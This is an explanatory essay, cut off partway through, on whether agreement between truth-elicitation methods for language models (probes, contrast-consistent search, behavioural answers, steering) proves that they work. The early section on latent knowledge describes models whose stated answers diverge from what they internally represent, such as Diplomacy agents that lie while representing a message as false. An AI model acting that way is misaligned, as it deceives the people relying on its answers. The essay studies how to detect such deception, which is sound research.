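# Does agreement between truth-elicitation methods show that they work?

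## The four kinds of method and the argument from their agreement

Truth elicitation is the attempt to find out what a language model takes to be true. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its answer to a question may not match the best information it has, so some researchers read the numbers it computes internally, and others change those numbers and observe the effect on its output. Many still just ask it. Researchers can score these methods against the right answers if they know them. One proposed check for questions nobody can answer is whether the methods agree with one another.

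Suppose historians want to know whether the same person wrote two unsigned medieval letters, and no surviving document settles the matter. They ask a language model whose training text included much medieval prose, and it answers "yes". A researcher then uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's internal numbers. She fitted it earlier to tell true statements from false ones on ordinary factual questions. The probe also returns "yes" for the letters. She concludes that the model believes the same person wrote both, and perhaps also that this belief is true.

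Those are separate conclusions, because the model could hold the belief and be wrong about the letters. The probe would then have detected the belief correctly, but the historians would still be misled.

### Latent knowledge and the missing labels

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and uses but does not necessarily state. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) describe how training can make a model's output differ from what it knows. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for engagement may produce text that is compelling but false. If human raters cannot evaluate an answer, training on their ratings favours answers that merely look right. Burns and colleagues also imagine agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each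 other. Such an agent might represent internally that a message is false while sending it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had already posed a similar problem under the name Eliciting Latent Knowledge. They wanted a solution that would work even in the worst case, whereas Burns's group asked how far one could get with existing models.

The model in the example may also never compute whether the sentence about the letters is true, even if it has learned every relevant habit of medieval scribes. Burns and colleagues point out that their approach needs a model that can evaluate whether a text is true and does so while reading it. Without that computation, the probe would still return "yes" or "no", because it has no other possible outputs.

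A label is the known correct answer to a question, supplied from outside the model. In the case of the letters, the label is missing because the experts don't know the answer. Even when experts do know the answer, they can lack the label that matters here, which is what the model believes. Suppose a model has absorbed the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. A method that correctly identified this belief would return "true" for the myth and be marked wrong when scored against the facts. A method that missed the belief but happened to track the facts would score better. Accuracy against factual labels therefore measures how well a method identifies beliefs only to the extent that the beliefs are correct.

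*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds a case in which the missing label concerns the model's reasons. As systems grow stronger, it is often easier to measure how well they perform a task than to learn why they act as they do. The talk concludes that either the methods for extracting knowledge or the checks on a model's stated reasons must work without labels.

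### Supervised probes

A supervised probe starts from texts already known to be true or false. The researcher runs each text through the model and records its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while reading. The model computes a new set of these numbers at each of its many layers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher has to choose which layer and token to use. Burns and colleagues used the last token in the last layer by default. This gives a long list of numbers, φ(x), for each text x.

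Next, a standard statistical procedure called logistic regression assigns a weight to each number in the list. It adds up the weighted numbers, plus a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights and the constant until the scores are near 1 for texts labeled "true" and near 0 for texts labeled "false". The probe scores a new text the same way and counts it as "true" if the score is above 0.5. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far along that direction the text's activations lie.

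The labels specify which distinction the researcher wants the probe to find, so Burns and colleagues treated their own supervised probe as a ceiling for the label-free methods. In the case of the letters, though, the labels came from other questions. The researcher has to assume that whatever separated true from false among ordinary facts also separates them for a disputed attribution. Fitting a method on questions people can answer and using it on questions they can't is called easy-to-hard generalisation, and nobody has made it dependable. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress-tested both these techniques and label-free ones on datasets they built around three realistic difficulties. No technique did well reliably, including the ensembles and the mixtures of both approaches that they tried as remedies.

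### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, fits a probe without labels. It uses a logical property of truth, that the two answers to a clear yes-no question cannot both be true. If a probe's score is the probability that a text is true, its scores for the two opposite answers to one question should add up to 1.

The researcher starts with a set of questions without answers and writes each one out twice, once with each possible answer, to make a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is one half, x⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No" is the other, x⁻. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the tone of a film review. The researcher then runs the model on both halves and records φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

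The two halves of a pair differ in their last word as well as in truth, so a probe could give 1 to every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every text that ends in "No". Its scores would be perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, but they would carry no information about any question. CCS therefore normalises the activations first. It subtracts the average of φ(x⁺) over all the questions from each φ(x⁺), then does the same separately for the φ(x⁻). This gives the two groups the same average, which removes the constant part of the difference between "Yes" and "No". (The published version also rescales the numbers, which matters less.) Whatever varies from question to question remains, and the hope is that this is mostly truth.

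The probe itself has the same form as before, a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Write p(x) for its score on the normalised activations. Since there are no labels to match, CCS chooses the weights by minimising two penalties. The consistency loss punishes scores that fail to add up to 1:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

A probe could satisfy this by giving 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss removes that escape by requiring at least one half of each pair to score near 0:

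min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

This too has a trivial solution of its own, a score of 0 for both halves, which the consistency loss rules out. CCS adds the two losses together and averages the sum over all pairs. A few values show how the losses combine:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
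| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In practice the search begins from random weights and can get stuck, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a question they then averaged the evidence from the two halves:

½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

The last two rows of the table both have zero loss but give opposite answers when a result above 0.5 is read as "yes". Replacing every score p with 1 − p does not change the consistency loss, and it does not change the confidence loss if the scores in each pair add up to 1. CCS can sort the questions into two groups, but its loss does not determine which group is "yes".

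Burns and colleagues settled this by computing test-set accuracy both ways round and reporting the higher figure. This uses only one bit of information from the labels, but that bit decides whether a result counts as 30 or 70 per cent correct, and no result can fall below 50 per cent. On 400 questions, the size of most of their test sets for a single prompt wording, random guessing would average about 52 per cent under this rule. The distortion is small when a method is otherwise sound, but the rule cannot be used on unlabelled questions.

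Their appendix sketches a way to do without it. Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. If one group contains the true statements and the other the false ones, exactly one of these two statements is true. "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must then be false, so whichever group CCS puts it in is the false one. Joining the statements with "or" must give a true statement, which should go in the other group. The paper presents this as possible in principle for models that can evaluate such compound statements, but does not use it in its evaluations.

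If a researcher without labels decides which side of CCS's split means "true" by picking the one that matches the model's own answers more often, CCS and the model will agree at least half the time, whatever CCS has found. This easier fix therefore undermines any later comparison between the two.

In the same paper, Burns and colleagues also tried another label-free method, PCA on contrast pairs, which subtracts one half of each normalised pair from the other and takes the direction in which these differences vary most. It did nearly as well as CCS, which beat the models' own answers by four percentage points on average. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues have since reported a label-free algorithm that competes with training on human labels on common misconceptions, on checking solutions to school mathematics and on judging helpfulness. They could make this comparison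 because human labels exist for those tasks.

### Behavioural answers

The behavioural answer is what the model says when asked a question, or the candidate answer to which it gives the higher probability. Given a prompt containing the question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researcher uses these to compute the probability of each candidate answer. Burns and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer and counted the answer with the higher average as the model's choice.

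Models often favour one answer, such as "yes", whatever the question. The usual correction, calibration, is to shift the threshold until the answers divide in a sensible proportion. In the paper, shifting it until exactly half the answers came out each way raised accuracy by about five points on average. An even split suited the test data because the researchers had balanced the two labels beforehand. Calibration can therefore bring in information about the correct answers without using any individual label. With a batch of disputed attributions, nobody knows whether half of them are right or a tenth.

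### Steering

Steering uses a direction in activation space, often one that a probe has found. As the model processes a question, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction to the activations at a chosen layer, and the model continues its computation from the altered activations. The researcher then measures the change in the model's behaviour by comparing the probability of "yes" with and without the addition.

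For the letters, the researcher might add her probe's direction while the model reads "One person wrote both letters", then ask whether the statement is true. If "yes" becomes more probable when she adds the direction and less probable when she subtracts it, the direction has some causal influence on the answer. However, adding the direction can also push the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

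A steering experiment tests the probe's direction and doesn't answer the question of who wrote the letters. When someone reports that a probe and a steering experiment agree, they mean that the output changed as expected from the probe's direction. This is a different kind of agreement from two methods both answering "yes".

### What the methods have in common

| Method | Activations | Prompt wording | Contrast format | Human labels | Model outputs |
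|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Reads them | Depends on it | Optional | Needed for fitting | Not used |
| CCS | Reads them | Depends on it | Required | Not needed for fitting; often used to choose the sign | Not used |
| Behavioural answer | Does not read them, but the output is computed from them | Depends on it | Often compares the same two candidate answers | Not needed when asking; may have shaped the model | Is the output |
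| Steering | Changes them | Depends on it | Comes in with a direction from contrast pairs | Come in with a direction from a supervised probe | Measures how they change |

Every method in the table depends on how someone worded the prompt and, directly or indirectly, on the activations. "Not used" in the last column needs a qualification, because Burns and colleagues by default read the activations for both of their probes at the last layer, which is the layer the model computes its output from.

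The overlap in a real experiment can be larger than the table suggests. The same paper built its contrast pairs from the prompts it used to get behavioural answers, and its supervised probe took both halves of those pairs as input, so all three methods used the same wording and the same two candidate answers. Two of its six models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, do not readily answer questions without further training, so the researchers first trained them on a labelled dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. To compare the methods fairly, they also ran CCS on the retrained versions, but this means that any quirk the extra training introduced could have affected all three methods.

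### The argument from agreement

Some alignment researchers think that label-free methods are mostly useful for validation. They reason that adding whatever labels exist should only make a method more likely to work, so the reason to leave labels out is to run a test. A method that performs well only with labels has probably overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of the labelled examples. Their advice concerns questions whose answers people can look up afterwards. It could easily be extended to questions that nobody can look up, where a label-free method would be used to validate a supervised probe by checking that the two give the same answers.

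Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Several methods answer the same unlabelled questions, and their answers match far more often than unrelated guesses would.
2. The methods reach their answers by different routes, so a mistake by one of them gives no reason to expect the same mistake from another.
3. When methods with unrelated mistakes match this often, the best explanation is that all of them track what the model takes to be true.
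4. Therefore the methods work, and where they give the same answer to a question, that answer is what the model believes.

Anyone can check the first premise by counting. The second is harder to check, because identifying a mistake requires knowing the correct answer, which we don't have. Until someone finds a way around that, the case for the second premise rests on how the methods work. The table of ingredients is evidence against it, stronger for some pairs of methods than for others. A supervised probe and CCS that read the same layer on the same contrast pairs differ in little except how they choose their weights. A behavioural answer to a freshly worded question has less in common with either.

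For the third premise to hold, the model's own view must be the only thing the methods could converge on. But a model trained on human writing presumably also represents what most people would say, which rarely differs from the truth on ordinary questions.

The researcher with the two letters cannot yet use the argument, because she has compared only two methods on one question, and two coin flips would agree half the time.

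## What an agreement rate proves when no answers are known

Suppose the researcher turns a hundred disputed attributions into yes-no questions and finds that her probe and the model's answers agree on 90 of them. Their agreement rate, the share of questions on which the two methods give the same answer, is 90 per cent. (All the numbers in her story are invented.) Two fair coins, each tossed a hundred times, would almost never match that often, so something connects the methods. It could be the truth about the letters, but that depends on how the probe's mistakes relate to the model's.

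### Two methods

The probe has accuracy a₁, and the model's answers have accuracy a₂. Accuracy here means the share of questions answered correctly, but the arithmetic also works when accuracy is measured against any other yes-no target, such as what the model believes.

The simplest assumption is conditional independence. Among questions with the same true answer, a mistake by the probe then makes a mistake by the model neither more nor less likely. Assume also that each method errs equally often whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". The methods can agree by both being right, with probability a₁a₂, or by both being wrong, with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Two wrong answers to a yes-no question always match, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The expected agreement rate is therefore

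A = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If two methods each answer 70 per cent of yes/no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they are both right on 49 per cent of questions and both wrong on 9 per cent. They should therefore agree on 58 per cent, only eight points more than two coin flips would. To agree on 90 per cent, two equally accurate methods would each need an accuracy of about 95 per cent.

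So either the probe and the model are both remarkably good at attributing medieval letters, or they make the same mistakes. To see how many mistakes they could share, drop both assumptions and let w be the share of questions that both get wrong. Adding up the two error rates counts those questions twice. It counts each disagreement once, because exactly one of two disagreeing methods is wrong. Disagreements make up 1 − A of the questions, so

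(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂) = (1 − A) + 2w

which rearranges to

w = (A − a₁ − a₂ + 1)/2

Two methods with 70 per cent accuracy that agree 90 per cent of the time are therefore both wrong on 25 per cent of questions. For the invented hundred letters, the full count would be:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 65 | 5 |
| Probe wrong | 5 | 25 |

The model repeats 25 of the probe's 30 mistakes, compared with the nine expected if their mistakes were independent. A researcher who keeps only the answers on which the two methods agree therefore gains little, since 65 of those 90 answers are right (72 per cent), which is hardly better than using the probe alone. If the methods' mistakes were independent, they would agree on only 58 questions, but 49 of those answers (84 per cent) would be right. When the methods' accuracy is held constant, a higher agreement rate means that each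 agreed answer is less likely to be right.

The researcher can't fill in this table, since she sees only that the methods agreed 90 times and disagreed 10 times. But she can use the disagreements to set a minimum on the methods' combined errors, without assuming anything about the methods. Because w cannot be negative, the two error rates must sum to at least 1 − A. If the probe and the model had disagreed on 40 of the 100 letters, they would have made at least 40 mistakes between them, and at least one of them would have made 20 or more.

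A high agreement rate does not guarantee low error rates. The value of w can be as large as A, in which case every agreed answer is wrong and the error rates sum to 1 + A. The sum could be anywhere from 10 to 190 per cent at 90 per cent agreement, and from 0 to 200 per cent at full agreement.

The assumption about "yes" and "no" questions also matters, even when the mistakes are independent. Two methods that ignore the question and each return "yes" at random 90 per cent of the time will both return "yes" on 81 per cent of questions and both return "no" on 1 per cent, so they agree 82 per cent of the time. If half the true answers are "yes", each method is only 50 per cent accurate. Their errors are conditionally independent, but 90 per cent of them fall on questions whose answer is "no". The researcher could catch this without labels by counting how often each method returns "yes" and working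 out how much agreement those counts would produce by chance.

### Rules that read separate evidence

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when they had plenty of text but few labels. In 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed co-training, in which each item comes in two parts and a separate rule classifies each part. For example, to label whether a phrase refers to a person, an organisation or a place, one rule looks only at the phrase and the other only at the words around it.

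In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester use the agreement between two such rules to bound their errors. They assume that the two parts of an item are conditionally independent given its label. For example, once someone knows that a phrase names a place, knowing the particular phrase doesn't help them predict the words around it. One rule's output can then carry information about the other's only through the label, so if the rules agree often, each must carry a good deal of information about the label. Finding such a pair of rules requires no labelled data.

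The bound works separately for each label. Take the items that the rule for surroundings classifies as "place", and let d be the share of them on which the rule for phrases disagrees. With unlimited data, the phrase rule's error rate on the corresponding true class is at most

d/(1 − 2d)

provided that d is below one half for every label. If d is 5 per cent, the error rate is at most 5.6 per cent. If d is 20 per cent, the limit rises to 33 per cent. With a finite sample, the theorem adds a margin that shrinks as the number of items grows and widens with the length of the rules. It also lets a rule abstain, and then counts only the items on which it has an opinion.

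The theorem gives no bound for the two methods that return "yes" nine times out of ten, because its condition has to hold for each label. When one method returns "no", the other disagrees 90 per cent of the time, far above the limit of one half.

Even when a bound does follow, the theorem shows only that the rules can separate the classes, not that they label them correctly. With two labels, the rules may have "yes" and "no" swapped. Dasgupta and colleagues describe this as the best anyone can do with unlabelled data, and propose using a small number of labels to determine which class is which.

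The independence assumption is harder to satisfy for a supervised probe and CCS, which may read the same activations. The proof also applies to whichever property makes the two parts independent, whether or not that property is truth. If two methods have in common only that they pick up the tone of a question, the theorem limits their errors about tone. Dasgupta and colleagues thought the assumption was at best approximately true in practice. They suggested working out how much the bound would weaken if the two parts shared a little information beyond the label, but left that for later work.

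### Estimating accuracy from three methods

With two methods, the researcher has one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies. A third method gives her three rates and three unknowns, which is enough to solve for all of them if the earlier assumptions hold. It helps to replace each accuracy a with 2a − 1, which is 1 for a method that is always right, 0 for a coin and −1 for a method that is always wrong. For methods i and j, the formula for expected agreement then becomes

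2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Suppose she adds CCS to her comparison, and finds that the probe and CCS agree on 74 per cent of a large set of letters, the probe and the model on 66 per cent, and CCS and the model on 62 per cent. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. To isolate the probe, she multiplies the two figures that involve it and divides by the one that doesn't:

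(0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so the probe's accuracy is 90 per cent. Dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for CCS, an accuracy of 80 per cent, and dividing 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.4 for the model, an accuracy of 70 per cent. She has apparently worked out the accuracy of all three methods without knowing who wrote any of the letters.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used agreement rates to estimate the accuracies of classifiers on two real datasets from unlabelled examples alone. Their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. In a longer work of the same title, Platanios (2015) starts from the case of independent errors, where the solution is exact. The 2014 methods can also relax that assumption. They use optimisation to search for error rates that fit the observed agreement.

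The estimates need a lot of questions, though. With only a hundred letters, chance could easily make CCS and the model agree on 57 instead of 62. Putting 57 per cent into the same calculation gives the probe an accuracy of about 102 per cent. The calculation magnifies chance errors because it divides by a small number, which shrinks further as the methods get closer to guessing.

The simple formula can also mislead when methods have different error rates on questions whose true answer is "yes" and those whose true answer is "no". Each method then has two accuracies, and nobody knows what share of the true answers are "yes". Three methods that each return "yes" at random 90 per cent of the time would agree pairwise on 82 per cent of questions, and the formula would estimate each one's accuracy at 90 per cent. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points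 out that the agreement rate discards much of the available information by reducing the counts of every pattern of answers to a single number. Three yes-no methods can produce eight patterns, and the frequencies of all eight also show how often each method returns "yes". According to *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014), when classifiers make independent errors, estimating their accuracies requires only one further number, the balance between the two classes. One of the paper's methods estimates that balance with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

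Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), a later paper that adds logical rules to the approach, mentions a medical method that applies the same tests to several populations. The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in all of them and that the results are conditionally independent. Two tests and two populations then give as many equations as unknowns. Each population supplies three free frequencies, which makes six equations for six unknowns: two accuracies for each test and the rate of disease in each population. To do the same with the letters, she would need a second archive with a different share of common authors, and she would have to assume that her methods work equally well in both.

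### When the methods track an opinion

In another version of the story, every prompt includes an archivist's opinion about the two letters. The archivist is guessing and is right half the time. All three methods pick up this opinion instead of the truth. The probe matches it on 90 per cent of questions, CCS on 80 per cent and the model on 70 per cent, and their mismatches are independent of one another.

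The probe and CCS now agree whenever both match the archivist or both fail to, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of questions. The other two pairs agree on 66 and 62 per cent. These rates are the same as before, so the researcher again estimates accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent. In fact, each method is right only 50 per cent of the time, because the archivist is guessing. Counting all eight patterns of answers wouldn't help her, because their frequencies are also the same in both stories if the archivist's opinion is "yes" as often as the true answer is.

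If the archivist is a competent scholar who is right 75 per cent of the time, the agreement rates still don't change, but the real accuracies are 70, 65 and 60 per cent. This case is more worrying in practice, because all three methods would beat chance in a few spot checks against letters of known authorship, which could easily satisfy the researcher.

The assumption of conditional independence fails. When the archivist is wrong, the probe, CCS and the model all tend to be wrong together, so their errors are dependent even when the truth is held constant. They are independent only when the archivist's opinion is held constant. Assuming that the errors are independent given the truth therefore means assuming that there is no archivist, or anything else that could mislead several methods at once. Interpreting the percentages from the equations as percentages of correct answers depends on that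 assumption.

*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* describes an experiment that created this situation with real models. Each prompt contained a film review and stated, at random, either that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. CCS and PCA on contrast pairs predicted Alice's opinion well and the tone of the review poorly.

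Agreement rates also can't distinguish a set of methods from the same set with every answer reversed. If three methods are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, reversing their answers makes them right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, but their agreement rates stay at 74, 66 and 62 per cent. The reversal changes the sign of every 2a − 1, and the signs cancel because the equations multiply these terms in pairs. On a poster for the 2017 paper, Platanios, Poon and colleagues list this as a reason for needing an extra assumption to identify the error rates. The usual assumption is that most of the methods do better than chance. This is reasonable for classifiers trained with labels, but harder to justify for CCS, whose loss doesn't determine which of its two answers means "true".

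Logical rules can help detect reversed answers. One of the poster's examples is that nothing is both a bird and a fish. A chair is neither, so a set of classifiers with every answer swapped would call it both and break the rule. Burns and colleagues' suggestion of joining statements with "and" and "or" works in much the same way. But it may not rule out the archivist, because an archivist's opinions can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

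### How much agreement should raise confidence

The researcher could also start from how likely she thought each explanation was before comparing the methods. Suppose she gave a probability of 0.3 to all three methods tracking the truth, 0.3 to all of them tracking one rival, such as the archivist's opinion, and 0.4 to each producing independent noise. For simplicity, assume that tracking is perfect. She then finds that the three methods give identical answers to ten questions.

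If all three methods track the same thing, identical answers are certain. If they produce noise, all three match on any one question with probability ¼, and on ten questions with probability (¼)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Bayes' theorem multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed answers, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Explanation | Before | Probability of ten identical sets of answers | After |
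|---|---|---|---|
| All track the truth | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All track the rival | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Independent noise | 0.4 | about 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 |

The agreement raised the probability that the methods track the truth from 0.3 to 0.5, but only by eliminating noise, and it raised the probability of the rival explanation by the same amount. Another thousand questions on which the methods agreed would leave both at 0.5, because both explanations predict agreement equally well. If she had initially thought the rival only a tenth as likely as the truth, she would finish at ten to one in favour of the truth, but those odds would come from the reasons she had before the comparison.

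Strong agreement can even be evidence that the methods are not tracking the model's view of the truth. A model may have only a weak and uncertain view on a disputed attribution, and methods that try to read a weak signal will often differ. An opinion written in the prompt is much easier to read. Suppose that two methods would agree on 80 per cent of such questions if they tracked the model's view of the truth, and on 98 per cent if they tracked the archivist's opinion. The probability that they agree on 20 questions out of 20 is then 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, if they track the model's view, and 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, if they track the archivist's. That makes perfect agreement about 58 times as likely if they track the archivist's opinion. A researcher who expects near-perfect agreement on hard questions should therefore have some reason to think that the model finds them easy.

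### What independence requires

Philosophers of science have studied the same inference for thermometers, microscopes and telescopes. Many accept some form of the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. They disagree about what makes evidence diverse.

William Wimsatt held that different ways of detecting something should fail independently. Schupbach sets out the argument for this in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*. If n independent methods each have probability p of misleading us, the probability that they all do is pⁿ, so on this view adding methods always helps. If three methods each have a 30 per cent chance of failure, the chance that all three fail is 2.7 per cent.

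Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found that independent instruments are sometimes worse than one instrument used twice. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case its report is always correct. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the facts are. They compare two positive reports from separate instruments with two from a single instrument, and show that the separate instruments confirm the hypothesis more strongly only if

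2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

When a and r are both low, two positive reports from a single instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments. A randomiser that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so a second positive report makes it more credible that the instrument is reliable. With two instruments, the reliability of each has to be established separately.

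Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like this. His example is an economist who calculates the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment, then runs the same command again on the same data. If the correlation is misleading, it will be misleading in the same way both times. Claveau therefore modelled an unreliable source as biased in a fixed direction. The following figures use his simplified form of the model with two invented pairs of values, for a hypothesis that starts at 50 per cent:

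| Evidence | Probability of the hypothesis if r = 0.7, a = 0.5 | Probability of the hypothesis if r = 0.2, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 85% | 69% |
| Two, from separate instruments | 97% | 84% |
| Two, from one instrument that may be a randomiser | 91% | 88% |
| Two, from one instrument that may have a fixed bias | 85% | 69% |

A probe is more like Claveau's economist than a randomiser, because running it again on the same activations gives the same score and so adds no evidence. A second probe that reads the same layer and was trained on the same examples may add only a little.

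Claveau's change restores the thesis when sources are either completely independent or completely dependent. Between those extremes it still has exceptions, although in his model they arise only if the sources are at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, extend the model to sources that test different consequences of a hypothesis and find exceptions even when the sources are probably reliable. They conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb at best. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, attribute the conflicting results to how each model represents unreliability. Their explanation seems right for the letters as well, because a probe that tracks the archivist gives varied and fairly accurate reports about the wrong thing, unlike a source that answers at random or always gives the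 same answer.

Elisabeth Lloyd, who writes about climate models, proposed a different requirement. Two results are diverse in her sense if each supports the hypothesis by the same amount whether or not the other is known. Branden Fitelson had shown that this holds if the results are conditionally independent, meaning independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

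Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that good scientific evidence regularly meets none of these requirements. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and he then saw the same motion with other kinds of pollen and with powdered minerals. Later physicists used the accumulated experiments as evidence that invisible movements in the liquid cause the motion. The experiments had much in common, including the water and the way of suspending the particles, so they could easily have failed together. They were also not independent on the assumption that the physicists were wrong. If something in pollen causes the motion, seeing one kind of pollen move makes it much more likely that other kinds will move too.

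For Schupbach, a new experiment adds diversity if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier ones left standing. Tests with other pollens ruled out the idea that the shape of the first grains mattered, and tests with minerals ruled out a vital force in living things. On this account, comparing two probes that differ in only one respect can be valuable if that difference helps distinguish the truth from a plausible rival. A probe and a direct question to the model may have much less in common and still be a poor test, because both could be tracking the archivist. Philosophers still dispute how widely the account applies. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines its limits when the agreeing results come from theoretical models instead of experiments.

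Schupbach also works out how much a successful test should raise confidence. Give each explanation a weight, equal to its starting probability multiplied by the probability of the earlier results if it is true. Let T be the weight of the truth, R the weight of the rival and C the weight of everything else, and let C′ be what remains of C after the new result. If the truth predicts the new result almost with certainty and the rival almost rules it out, then the probability of the truth rises by a factor of about

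(T + R + C)/(T + C′)

Suppose the researcher reverses the archivist's opinion in every prompt, leaves the questions unchanged, and gets the same answers from all three methods. That result is unlikely if the methods were tracking the archivist's opinion. In the earlier example, noise had already been ruled out, T and R were both 0.3, and C was practically zero, so the probability that the methods track the truth rises from 50 per cent to nearly 100.

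That result holds only if she has listed every serious rival. If she had started by giving a probability of 0.1 to some feature she hadn't thought of, and lowered the probability of noise to 0.3 to make room, the probability of the truth after the agreement would have been 43 per cent. Reversing the archivist's opinion would then multiply this by 0.7/0.4 and bring it to 75 per cent. To reduce the remaining 25 per cent, she would have to suggest what the other feature might be and find questions on which it and the truth predict different answers.

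## Contrast-consistent search and PCA agree, sometimes on the wrong feature

The case for CCS began with questions whose answers people already knew. In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried it on ten datasets, which included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and yes-no questions about a passage of text. They averaged the results over five of their six models and left out the sixth, T0, because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. These are the percentages of correct answers:

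| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural answers, calibrated | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The supervised probe beat CCS by 12.5 points, so CCS missed a good deal of the information about the answers in the activations. PCA scored about a point below CCS on average but beat it on RoBERTa.

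CCS also transferred between tasks. Burns and colleagues fitted it to one dataset and tested it on the others, which sometimes used different words for the two candidate answers. Probes fitted to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy, slightly better than probes fitted and tested on the same task. This result would be surprising if CCS had only learned which answer was more common in a dataset. A single contrast pair was sometimes enough to find a good direction, although this varied a lot between datasets.

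PCA is a simple method, and Burns and colleagues took its success as a sign that truth is a salient feature, meaning one that accounts for much of the variation in the activations. But label-free methods may find whatever feature is most salient, and in these ten datasets that feature may often have been truth. Separating the two explanations would require prompts that contain something more conspicuous than the answer.

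The table also doesn't show how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. With average accuracies of 71.2 and 70.1 per cent, they could have agreed on anywhere from 41 to 99 per cent of the questions.

### What the CCS loss allows

*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and four colleagues at Google, December 2023) examines both problems. CCS rests on the idea that few features other than truth would give opposite, confident scores to the two halves of a contrast pair. The paper's first theorem shows that every yes-no property of the questions can do this.

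Take any property that sorts the questions into two groups, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number and 0 for the rest. Now define a probe that gives the "yes" half of each pair the score p(x⁺) = h and the "no" half the score p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its consistency loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

and its confidence loss is

min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

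because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe's final answer to the question is

½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The contrast-consistent search loss is lowest when one half of each pair scores 1 and the other scores 0, and which half scores 1 can vary from question to question. A probe that answers "yes" whenever a question has an even number of letters, and "no" otherwise, therefore has the lowest possible loss.

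The second theorem covers probes whose scores are not exactly 0 or 1. For any such probe and any desired pattern of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. The new probe subtracts both scores of a pair from 1 for exactly the questions whose answers need to change. As with the two reversed solutions of CCS, this swaps "yes" and "no" without changing the consistency loss. The theorem requires a small repair to the confidence loss so that scores near 1 count as confident, because the original counts only scores near 0.

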